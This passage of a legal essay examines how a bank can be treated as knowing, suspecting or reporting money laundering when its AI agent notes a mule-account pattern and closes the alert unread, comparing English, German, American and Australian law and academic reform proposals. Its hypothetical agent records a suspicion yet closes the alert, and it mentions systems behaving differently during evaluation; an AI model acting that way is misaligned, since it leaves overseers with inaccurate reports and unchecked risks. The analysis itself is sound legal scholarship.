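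This rule suits AI agents well because it concerns how a company organises information, so it makes little difference whether a clerk or an agent first noticed a fact that the company should have recorded. In the mule-account example, the agent wrote a note. If the customer later applied to another department for a loan, the application would give the bank a reason to search for his name.

The German rule mainly covers contracts, however. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice refused to combine employees' knowledge to show that a company had intentionally harmed someone in an immoral way. German judges will therefore combine employees' knowledge to decide what a seller should have disclosed, but for that kind of wrong they look for a human who was at fault.

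The warning about human ability also needs rethinking, because a bank's agent might search in seconds through ten million transactions that no person could remember. If the limit on what a company is treated as knowing depends on human memory, faster software does not change it. If the limit depends on whether the company had a realistic opportunity to find a fact, companies will be treated as knowing more each time search improves.

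### Reading a company's state of mind from its systems

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2025) sets out a theory called "systems intentionality", under which a company's states of mind exist in, and can be read from, the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. She therefore thinks a court does not always have to find a human whose mind counts as the company's. She compares a company to a cook who claims to be baking a cake but makes pancakes. One batch might be a mistake, but if the cook makes pancakes every week and never changes the recipe, we can conclude that the cook means to make them.

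Bant also argues that a company can be taken to know the critical features of its systems, because otherwise the systems would work only by luck. The company would have to prove that an apparent choice was an accident. Her theory covers automated tools. She thinks code has no autonomy, but its default settings can be very good evidence of what the company wanted.

The High Court of Australia considered this idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered courses that students paid for with government loans. It removed enrolment safeguards that had protected people who were unsuited to the courses or did not realise they were enrolling. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the judges unanimously found the college's conduct unconscionable. Ashurst's *High Court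 finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that this finding did not require evidence that the decision makers had wanted students to suffer.

Two of the seven High Court judges who decided the case, Gordon and Edelman, adopted versions of the view that corporations think and act directly through their systems, in separate opinions. Bant thinks that two others arguably agreed with the relevant part of Gordon's opinion, and she accepts that the court only partly endorsed her theory. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* overstates the decision by reporting this view as the High Court's finding, and expects the decision to reach wrongdoing that involves AI.

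Gordon and Edelman also seem to differ about which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system can develop as a practice. Bant prefers Gordon's broader view, because otherwise senior managers could deny knowing about a practice the company had trained its staff to follow and rewarded them for following. Gordon's approach would be easier to apply to an AI agent whose instructions many junior employees had changed over time.

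Systems intentionality works best when the alleged wrong is in the system's design. If a bank tells its agent to close alerts quickly and arranges for nobody to read its notes, a judge could conclude that the bank meant to leave closed alerts unread. But a bank can know how its system works without knowing each fact that passes through it, so this theory would not show that the bank suspected the customer with the mule account.

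### Software as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would go further. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he applies to companies a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in the notebook he carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook serves as Otto's memory, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Diamantis argues that a company's algorithms can similarly be part of its mind, so the company should not escape responsibility just because the relevant thinking happened in software.

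The comparison with Otto depends partly on trust, because he accepts what is written in his notebook without checking it. A bank that treats every alert as a probable false alarm does not trust its software in this way, but a bank that lets its agent close alerts without review does. This creates a difficulty for a prosecutor. If the agent is part of the bank's mind, its decision to close an alert may mean that the bank honestly dismissed its own suspicion, as in *Da Silva*.

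### A formula for what a company knows

In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Elija Perrier tries to turn the extended-mind approach into a measurement. He scores each procedure that a company could use to establish a fact, such as a database search followed by a check. The score rises with the procedure's speed and reliability:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + T/τ\*) × (1 − ε)

Perrier calculates the total chance of error, ε, from three separate error rates as 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃), which assumes that the errors are independent.

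| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Expected time (or other cost) of the procedure | 20 seconds |
| τ\* | Reference time, at which the speed part of the score falls to one half | 60 seconds |
| ε₁ | Chance that the search misses the right record or finds a wrong one | 5% |
| ε₂ | Chance that the model misstates what it found | 4% |
| ε₃ | Chance that the final check gives the wrong result | 2% |
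| θ | Score at which the company counts as knowing | 0.7 |

The speed part is 1 ÷ (1 + 20/60) = 0.75. The reliability part is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.89. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.67, so the bank narrowly falls short of knowing about the link. If a faster computer cut the search to 10 seconds, the score would rise to 0.77 and the bank would count as knowing. When several procedures are available, the company gets the score of the best one.

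Perrier matches these scores to the law's mental states. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a procedure that scored highly enough, and constructive knowledge if such a procedure was available but the company did not run it. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided an accurate check that needed few resources, for example by moving incriminating documents to a store that its search tool does not cover. It is reckless if it relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that the procedure was unreliable. Perrier also proposes an index of the share of important facts a company can know, weighted by importance. A low value would be evidence of negligence.

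The measure is useful for constructive knowledge, where it makes sense to consider how easily a company could have found something out, but it works badly for actual knowledge. With a reference time of one minute, an analyst who spends an hour confirming the link with no chance of error would score only 1 ÷ (1 + 60), or 0.016, even though she knows about it. With a reference time of one day, she would score 0.96. Perrier says the reference time depends on the context, but no court has chosen one, and the choice can decide the case.

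The formula also leaves out the result of the search. It measures how well a company can settle a question, so the score is the same whether the answer is yes or no. Even a reliable procedure can produce unreliable positive results, as in the earlier example where most alerts were false.

Another odd result is that a bank could reduce its actual knowledge by testing its software less. To be cautious, Perrier replaces each measured error rate with a high estimate of the true one. If the bank measured the 5% search error in 200 tests, one of his methods would put the true rate at up to about 13.7%, with 95% confidence. Even with the other two rates unchanged, that would lower the 10-second search's score from 0.77 to just under 0.70, and the bank would no longer count as knowing. With 2,000 tests, the search would score about 0.74 and the bank would count as knowing again. Perrier would answer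 that avoiding tests can itself be evidence of recklessness or wilful blindness.

He tested the framework on two imaginary companies with the same 62 invented documents. One used a keyword search, and the other searched by meaning and had OpenAI's GPT-4 check the results. The company that searched by meaning scored 0.83 on all four tasks. The one that used keywords scored about 0.63 on two tasks and zero on the other two, where its keywords missed documents that used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing.

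Perrier calls these toy simulations, and they give little support to the legal thresholds. He simulated the search times, assuming that the older system would slow down in proportion to the number of documents. The scores imply a reference time of about 10 seconds. With a reference time of 20 seconds, the company with the older system would have scored about 0.77 on the two tasks where its search worked, and would have passed. The finding that keyword searches miss euphemisms is more convincing, but lawyers who search company emails already knew this well.

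### Three harmless facts

Suppose three departments of a bank each hold one fact:

- The mortgage department knows that an applicant earns £28,000 a year in a warehouse and says he has no other income or business.
- The business department knows that a new company importing phones received £600,000 in its first two months, which is not unusual for an importer.
- The security department knows that the same phone logs in to the applicant's personal account and the company's account. Relatives and bookkeepers often share devices, so this is not alarming either.

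Together, the facts suggest that a man who told the bank he had no business may be running one that handles £600,000. He may be lying to the bank or fronting for somebody else, or his sister may own the company and borrow his phone. A person who saw all three facts would have good reason to investigate. An AI agent with access to the three departments' records could connect the facts in a second, but nobody has asked it to.

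In England, a prosecutor would struggle to show a failure to report under section 330, because no employee suspected anything or received enough information to have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under the First Circuit's approach, a court could treat the bank as knowing all three facts, but a prosecutor who had to prove wilfulness would need to show more than that knowledge. The American duty to report fits these facts better, because together they may give the bank reason to suspect, though the bank would reply that it had no reason to combine them.

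The German questions address that reply most directly. The bank should have recorded all three facts, and the mortgage application gave it a reason to look for other accounts connected to the applicant. It is less clear that a lender would normally check which phones he used. In a contract dispute, a German court would have to decide whether a well-organised bank would have made that search.

### Whether cheap search widens what a company ought to know

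It seems unfair for a company to plead ignorance of something its AI agent could have found in a second, but the agent is that fast only when it is already clear which facts to connect. There are about 166 million ways to choose three records from 1,000, so an agent that spent a second on each combination would need more than five years. Better software can rule out most combinations at once, but it still needs some criterion for what is worth finding.

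Checking the results also takes more work than finding them. If the bank ran the same comparison on a million customers and 0.5% of them matched for innocent reasons, it would have 5,000 false leads, which would take 5,000 hours to investigate at an hour each. A fair estimate of what the bank could easily have known has to include that work.

Easy searching therefore adds most clearly to what a company ought to know when the company already has a reason to ask about a particular person. A lender considering this man's application has such a reason, and a one-second search for his other accounts is a small burden. It is harder to justify expecting a shop to search its records on every customer for possible crimes. Banks fall in between because they already have to monitor their customers generally, but even a bank can reasonably choose which patterns to look for.

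### Whether it pays to restrict the agent

A company that is responsible for every connection its agent makes may prefer to limit the information the agent can access. Suppose a bank's agent with access to every department would identify 50 launderers a year, and the bank's overworked staff would fail to report 10 of them. At £200,000 per failure, the bank would pay £2 million a year in penalties. If it kept the departments separate and the law counted only the connections the agent had actually made, the bank would pay nothing, and all 50 launderers would go unreported.

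The incentive changes if the bank is responsible for connections that a reasonable bank would have made. If keeping the departments separate was unreasonable, the bank could face penalties totalling £10 million for all 50 customers. The German rule has this advantage, since a company can't avoid being treated as knowing something by failing to organise its records. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites law professor Jennifer Arlen's related argument that a company's criminal liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself.

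Perrier's measure gives a less certain answer. His formula uses the best procedure available within the company, which would reward a bank for never building a good one. But in one of his examples, a bank has constructive knowledge of laundering because it had the data and staff to build a better detection system and chose not to. That avoids the bad incentive, but a court would have to guess the speed and error rate of a system that was never built.

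A company may restrict what an agent can read for reasons other than avoiding knowledge. An agent that can read everything is dangerous if a criminal takes control of it, and privacy law may limit how a bank combines its customers' records. A court would have to consider why the company restricted the agent and whether it was equally cautious elsewhere. A bank would have trouble relying on privacy if its marketing agent could read all three departments' records while its compliance agent could read only one department's.

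## Proposals for new legal standards

A bank that keeps its staff from reading what its AI agent finds can avoid several duties under existing law, especially those that depend on somebody knowing or suspecting something. Academics have proposed ways to stop this. Few of them had money laundering in mind, so applying their proposals to the mule account sometimes means filling in details.

### Objective standards for the people who use AI

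*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two rules. The first is that courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is that where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should judge the use of AI by whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

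Ayres and Balkin start with why the law uses subjective tests. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of making online threats understood that the messages would frighten people, because a purely objective test might scare others out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin think this reason does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

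If a court applied this approach to the mule account, it would examine how the bank had chosen, tested and supervised its agent, rather than whether anyone suspected the customer. The bank would probably be liable if it had never checked a closed alert, but might not be if it had tested the agent well, even though the agent was wrong about this customer.

It is less clear how well the software should have to perform. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Suppose reviewers across the industry wrongly clear an average of 35 of every 100 launderers. An agent that clears 30 behaves reasonably, even when it clears the mule account. If most banks switch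 to that agent, the average falls towards 30, and an older system that still clears 35 becomes unreasonable. That seems a good incentive for banks to upgrade, although a bank could seldom calculate its own rate or the industry's.

The best objection to Ayres and Balkin is that liability falls on people, so people's liberty is what matters. A compliance manager who might go to prison can be frightened into over-reporting, even if software can't. They answer that human beings were always the ones really affected, and that objective standards make it easier to hold the right ones responsible. This is convincing when the outcome is compensation or a fine on a company, but it is a poor reason to imprison a manager who suspected nothing. They are more cautious about individuals when they discuss defamation, where they would judge a person who publishes a language model's false claims mostly by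 the ordinary rules.

Liability may also change companies' behaviour less than hoped. Companies insure themselves against claims, so the threat of lawsuits makes them more careful only if insurers can price the risk or help to reduce it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurance does not seem to have improved practices much in cybersecurity, a similar field.

### Factors for treating an agent as knowing something

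Gervais and Nay would keep the mental element but let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when enough of five factors support it. They wrote the factors for intent, and the table shows how a court might adapt them to knowledge.

| Factor | What suggests intent | What might suggest knowledge | The mule account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chose its own means without real-time human control | It chose which records to open and worked out what they meant | Present |
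| Goal persistence | It adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its objective | It kept hold of the fact and used it in later steps | Doubtful, since the agent noted the pattern and then closed the alert |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design led people to trust it | Its user acted on its findings without checking them | Present |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Nobody can reconstruct what it took in | Depends on the logs |
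| Deployment context | It worked in a high-risk field, such as finance, or with vulnerable people | The same | Present |

Gervais and Nay think a court may draw an adverse inference against a company that controls a system and cannot explain what the system did. That would usefully discourage banks from deleting logs. But being unable to tell what an agent took in is not evidence that it took in anything, so opacity should affect only who has to prove what the agent knew.

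With three factors clearly present, a court in a civil case might well treat the agent as knowing about the transfers and attribute that knowledge to the bank. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system could meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law.

Gervais and Nay distinguish this from legal personhood. A court can attribute conduct under a single legal rule, they argue, whereas a legal person has rights and duties in every area of law. They add that responsibility stays with whoever is behind the system, and cite *Anderson v TikTok*, in which a federal appeal court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the platform's own conduct.

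That is a good answer, but a compliance officer would still find the factors hard to use. They have no weights, and a court would apply them years after the officer had to decide whether to report a customer. Gervais and Nay regard the variation between areas of law as an advantage, but the uncertainty it brings is a problem when a duty has a deadline.

### Finding fault in how people built the system

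Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's design as evidence that the people behind it were at fault. They call this "operational agency" and compare it to a Roman law rule. If an enslaved man traded with a fund his master had given him, creditors could not sue him, but they could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the transaction.

A court would begin with the system's goals, which stand in for intent. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence that its developers meant it to infringe copyright. An instruction to maximise user engagement above all else might show only recklessness or negligence when harm followed. The system's predictions stand in for foresight, so a developer could not call an outcome unforeseeable if the system had predicted it. Its safety features would be evidence of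 how much care people took. Mukherjee and Chang would then divide the blame using a graph of how the developers, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems influenced each other.

In the mule-account case, the agent's settings might show that the bank cared more about speed than accuracy. The bank also had a warning in its own logs, in the form of the note, and no safeguard against wrongly closed alerts. Together these would make a strong case for negligence, but they would not prove that anybody suspected the customer. If the supplier's model gave too little weight to small payments, then under the graph, the supplier would bear some of the blame.

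The main difficulty is that foresight becomes too easy to prove. Mukherjee and Chang count "embedded knowledge" from training data toward foreseeability, and a large language model's training data covers nearly every known type of crime, so its developer could hardly call any crime unforeseeable. They also compare a system's risk assessments to Ford's internal analyses of the Pinto's fuel system, which a court treated as evidence of what Ford knew. But people at Ford produced those analyses, while no human wrote or read the agent's assessment.

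Mukherjee and Chang reply that they claim only constructive knowledge, which does not require anyone to have read the warning. They leave the limits of embedded knowledge to the courts. A sensible judge would give much more weight to a warning about one named account than to anything the model read in training. Mukherjee and Chang's argument about intent is weaker, because it relies on *Bank of New England*, where the prosecutor had to prove wilfulness separately from the employees' collective knowledge.

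### Scoring how purposeful an agent is

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions. An evaluator would give it planning exercises, tasks that need several tools, and stress tests that disrupt its work. The evaluator would then score five features from 0 to 4:

- Purpose (P): it works towards a stable objective.
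- Foresight (F): it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- Volition (V): it starts things that nobody prompted it to do.
- Temporal commitment (T): it keeps to its plans over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence (C): its steps and explanations fit together.

The overall score is the average:

Score = (P + F + V + T + C) ÷ 5

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, putting it at level 3. They suggest that a lawyer might have to approve key clauses at that level.

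Suppose the bank's agent scored 4 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 3 for volition, 2 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average is 2.8, which puts the agent at level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend approval checkpoints and structured logs for moderate levels, and a regulator could criticise the bank for letting such an agent close alerts alone. If the bank then let the agent remember earlier reviews, and its temporal commitment score rose to 3, the average would be 3.0 and the agent would move to level 3.

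An evaluator who scored one point higher would have the same effect as that change to the software. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human scores may be unreliable and that a system might behave differently during evaluation. The equal weights are also questionable. Foresight is the feature closest to knowledge, yet a system that scored zero for it and full marks for everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3.

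An even bigger problem for reporting duties is that the score describes what an agent can generally do, while the duty depends on what it found out about one customer. Chiappetta and Mahari would say that they aim to set the right amount of supervision before anything goes wrong, which is reasonable. But they also suggest that developers can lower an agent's intentionality by limiting how far ahead it plans, which reduces its foresight. A bank could then get lighter supervision by making its agent worse at anticipating crime. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by assessing each feature separately, and they would restrict an agent with plenty of initiative but little foresight.

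### Treating what the agent processed as received

Parliament could instead legislate that a business is treated as receiving any information its AI agent processes while doing the task the business uses it for. The Fraud Act similarly treats typing a lie into a machine as telling a lie. Under such a rule, information about the transfers through the mule account would have come to the bank at 02:00. If a prosecutor could persuade a court that section 330 applies to companies, they could then rely on its reasonable-grounds test without arguing about what it means for information to come to a business while its staff are asleep.

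*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tentatively suggests a rule that an AI system knows any information it is given while it is working, and perhaps also facts that appeared often in its training data. The paper compares this with an American rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records. The company records rule would apply directly to a bank that uses the system, but under the suggested rule a court would still have to attribute the system's knowledge to the bank.

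A bank would not be liable merely because its software had received information. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person with that information would have suspected laundering, and section 330 requires a report only as soon as practicable, which ought to include time to sort through the results. These limits address the objection that no bank could review everything its software processes, and that a prosecutor with hindsight could always pick out the important clues from the ten million transactions an agent might read in a night.

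Parliament would have to word the rule so that it applies to the business and not to its employees, since otherwise a clerk could receive the transfers while asleep. Like the German approach to company records, the rule should also cover information that a reasonable business would have had its agent process, so that a bank could not avoid the rule by giving its agent fewer records.

### An offence of failing to prevent

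Britain already has offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. A company can be guilty if somebody associated with it commits the underlying crime, even if no senior person knew. It has a defence if it can prove it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

As they stand, these offences do not fit AI agents. The Law Commission notes that some provisions make a company criminally liable when an associated natural person commits an offence, but an AI agent is not a natural person and cannot commit one. Parliament would need to create an offence that does not require an associated offender. A bank might be guilty if criminal money passed through an account, its systems held information that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, and it failed to report in time, unless it could prove that it had reasonable procedures.

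The bank in the example would then have to show that it had tested its agent and checked a sensible sample of closed alerts. A court would surely ask why nobody had reviewed a closed alert whose own notes named a known criminal pattern. If the bank had no answer, it could be convicted even though none of its employees suspected anything. The same mistake by an agent could end in acquittal if the bank had good checks.

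Critics of such offences worry that a 200-page manual and a consultant's certificate may look like reasonable procedures even if the agent keeps closing the wrong alerts. The concern is fair, but an agent's work is easier to test than a human compliance department's. An expert witness could run the same agent on 1,000 old alerts with known outcomes and tell the court how many it wrongly closed. It also seems fair to make the bank prove its defence, since it has the logs and test results, and only the bank would be punished.

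### Duties on the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and impose legal duties on AI agents directly. An agent would be a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The law already protects young children and people in comas while demanding little or nothing of them, and they see no logical obstacle to imposing duties on an entity without giving it rights. They accept that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder.

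They worry most about government, where an official may refuse an illegal order but an AI agent might carry it out unless its developers designed it to follow the law. They therefore want some governments to test agents before using them in sensitive roles, but are less sure what to require of private companies. They also list duties legislators could impose on people, such as a duty on developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that does not.

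A law-following agent at the bank would have referred the mule account to the nominated officer if it judged that the law required a report. It would also have refused an instruction never to describe a customer as suspicious, if the purpose was to avoid reporting. If the bank had knowingly bought an agent that was not designed to follow the law, the bank could be liable for using it.

If an AI agent has a duty to report suspicions, the law needs a test for whether it has one. O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts consider the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and scientific evidence about its internal workings. Alternatively, legislators could drop the mental element and ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking such an offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human version.

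In a vote at the Institute for Law & AI's workshop, participants split evenly on whether a human mental state is what the person experiences or whatever best explains that person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred the second view. That view would not help a prosecutor much here, because if an agent writes "fits a mule account" and then closes the alert, the simplest explanation may be that it did not suspect the customer.

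Some critics fear that imposing duties on software will distract attention from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that recognising agents as actors makes developers' responsibilities clearer, because it more accurately describes developers as creating and directing a new kind of actor. Others argue that an agent could not have a fair hearing without some rights, such as a right to appeal. The Institute accepts this but thinks agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. It cites Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, who looks for existing legal entities with similarly limited rights and duties.

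The question of rights has little bearing on the bank. A duty on the agent is of little use without a penalty for breaking it, and the agent has no money to pay a fine. In practice the bank would bear the penalty, so Parliament might as well give the bank the duty. The stronger part of the proposal is the requirement to design and test agents properly before anyone uses them.

### Knowing which agent did what

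Any of these rules would be hard to apply if nobody could tell which agent had read which records. Suppose the bank's agent divides the review among three copies of itself, all of which have shut down by morning. One reads the transfers, another reads the customer's file, and the third closes the alert after reading only the other two copies' summaries.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI systems. Thin identity connects every action of an AI system to a human principal, much as banking rules connect transactions to identifiable customers. Thick identity picks out an AI agent as a persistent unit with its own stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

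Thin identity is enough to hold the bank responsible. The bank would have to record which version of the model it used, what instructions it gave, which records each copy opened, what the copies told each other and who approved the arrangement. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention "agent IDs", which could certify that an agent had passed tests of whether it follows the law. Only a legal system that punished the agents themselves would need thick identity, and it would have to decide whether the three copies were one offender or three.

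### Legal personality

The most radical reform would be to make some AI systems legal persons. The European Parliament raised the idea in 2017, a group of experts objected in an open letter, and nothing further came of it. The Law Commission discusses the option but does not recommend it.

The Commission gives three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. It could fill gaps in liability, it could encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and AI systems that could be liable might have an incentive to develop safely. But developers might use AI systems as shields against claims they ought to face. The systems would also need money or other assets to be meaningfully accountable, which would be complicated to arrange. Legislators would still have to decide which systems qualified, what rights and duties they had, and whether their owners had limited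 liability. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough for legal personality, and notes that granting it would not automatically solve the legal problems.

In the United States, giving an AI agent legal personality would make it easier to attribute its knowledge to the bank. The AI agent could then be the bank's legal agent, so a court could impute its knowledge to the bank under the Restatement without relying on an analogy.

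Giving AI agents legal personality could make things worse in England. Tesco had a defence because its shop manager was "another person", and an AI agent with legal personality might also count as one. A bank could then give its agent £10,000, let it close thousands of alerts, and leave the agent liable for any it wrongly closed.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, such as companies and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them, and making an agent a legal person would not supply that human.

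To prevent this liability shield, Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate tracing it to the company, and the owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. AI systems need resources to achieve their goals, so the threat of losing the company's assets should discourage them from breaking the law. But this threat works only on a system with lasting goals, which an agent that starts afresh with each alert may not have. A court would still have to decide whether the A-corp had suspected the customer.

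### How the proposals compare

The table applies four tests to each proposal as a way of dealing with duties to know, suspect or report.

| Proposal | Does it close the gap? | Does it punish the blameless? | Does it reward not looking? | Can a court apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | Mostly | It could, if individuals face criminal charges | No | Yes, from records of testing and supervision |
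| Gervais and Nay's factors | Partly, mainly in civil cases | Probably not | Somewhat, since an agent with less initiative counts for less | Yes, but the result is hard to predict |
| Operational agency | For negligence and constructive knowledge | It could, if all training data counts as foresight | Not much | Yes, with access to technical records |
| Functional intentionality scores | No | No | Yes, if a bank can lower its score by reducing foresight | Not until somebody validates the test |
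| Deemed receipt | Yes, under an objective test | Not if only businesses are liable | Yes, unless it covers what the agent should have processed | Yes, from logs |
| Failure to prevent | Yes | Rarely, because of the defence | No, if reasonable procedures include looking | Yes, since the business must prove its defence |
| Duties on the agent | Mainly through duties on people | It could, under strict liability | No | Only with good records and a test of suspicion |
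| Legal personality | No | No, but it may protect the guilty | Yes, if a company can leave the blame with its agent | No more easily than now |

The proposals that do most to close the gap do not require a guilty mind. This makes them unsuitable for offences such as fraud, where the conduct is wrong mainly because of the guilty mind, but it is much less of a problem for a duty to pass information to the police.

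Combining deemed receipt with an offence of failing to prevent looks best for that duty, provided that only the business can be guilty. Deemed receipt would settle when the bank had the information, and the defence to the offence would protect a bank that had used it sensibly, so a court would not have to decide whether software can suspect anyone.

### Reporting everything and reading nothing

A simpler rule would treat a bank as suspecting every customer its software flags. In the earlier example, the bank would have to report 5,085 customers, of whom 90 were launderers. If the authorities spent two hours on each report, they would need 10,170 hours, or 113 hours for each launderer. The innocent customers' payments might also be delayed, as Shah's were.

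Banks could do the same under a less extreme rule. Suppose a report costs the bank £50, the penalty for failing to report a launderer is £200,000 and the authorities discover one in ten of these failures. A flagged customer has a 1.8% chance of being a launderer, so not reporting that customer costs the bank about £350 on average. Reporting every flagged customer is cheaper. A defence of reasonable procedures changes this calculation, because a bank that has investigated an alert properly no longer risks the penalty.

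If an agent's output had no legal effect until a human read it, the bank's cheapest option would be to make sure nobody read it, and the 90 launderers its software had flagged would keep their accounts.

Careful checking falls between these extremes. After the two further checks in the earlier example, about 58 launderers and 50 innocent customers remained. Reporting them all would take up about 216 hours of the authorities' time, or less than four hours for each launderer, but more launderers would escape. A court applying the defence would have to judge whether the bank had struck a reasonable balance, including in how sensitive it made its alerts.

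Under the combined rule, the bank would have received the information about the mule account at 02:00. A reasonable bank would probably have had someone read the agent's note that morning. If the bank had no procedure for such a review, it could be convicted of failing to prevent the offence, but the clerk who was asleep at the time could not.
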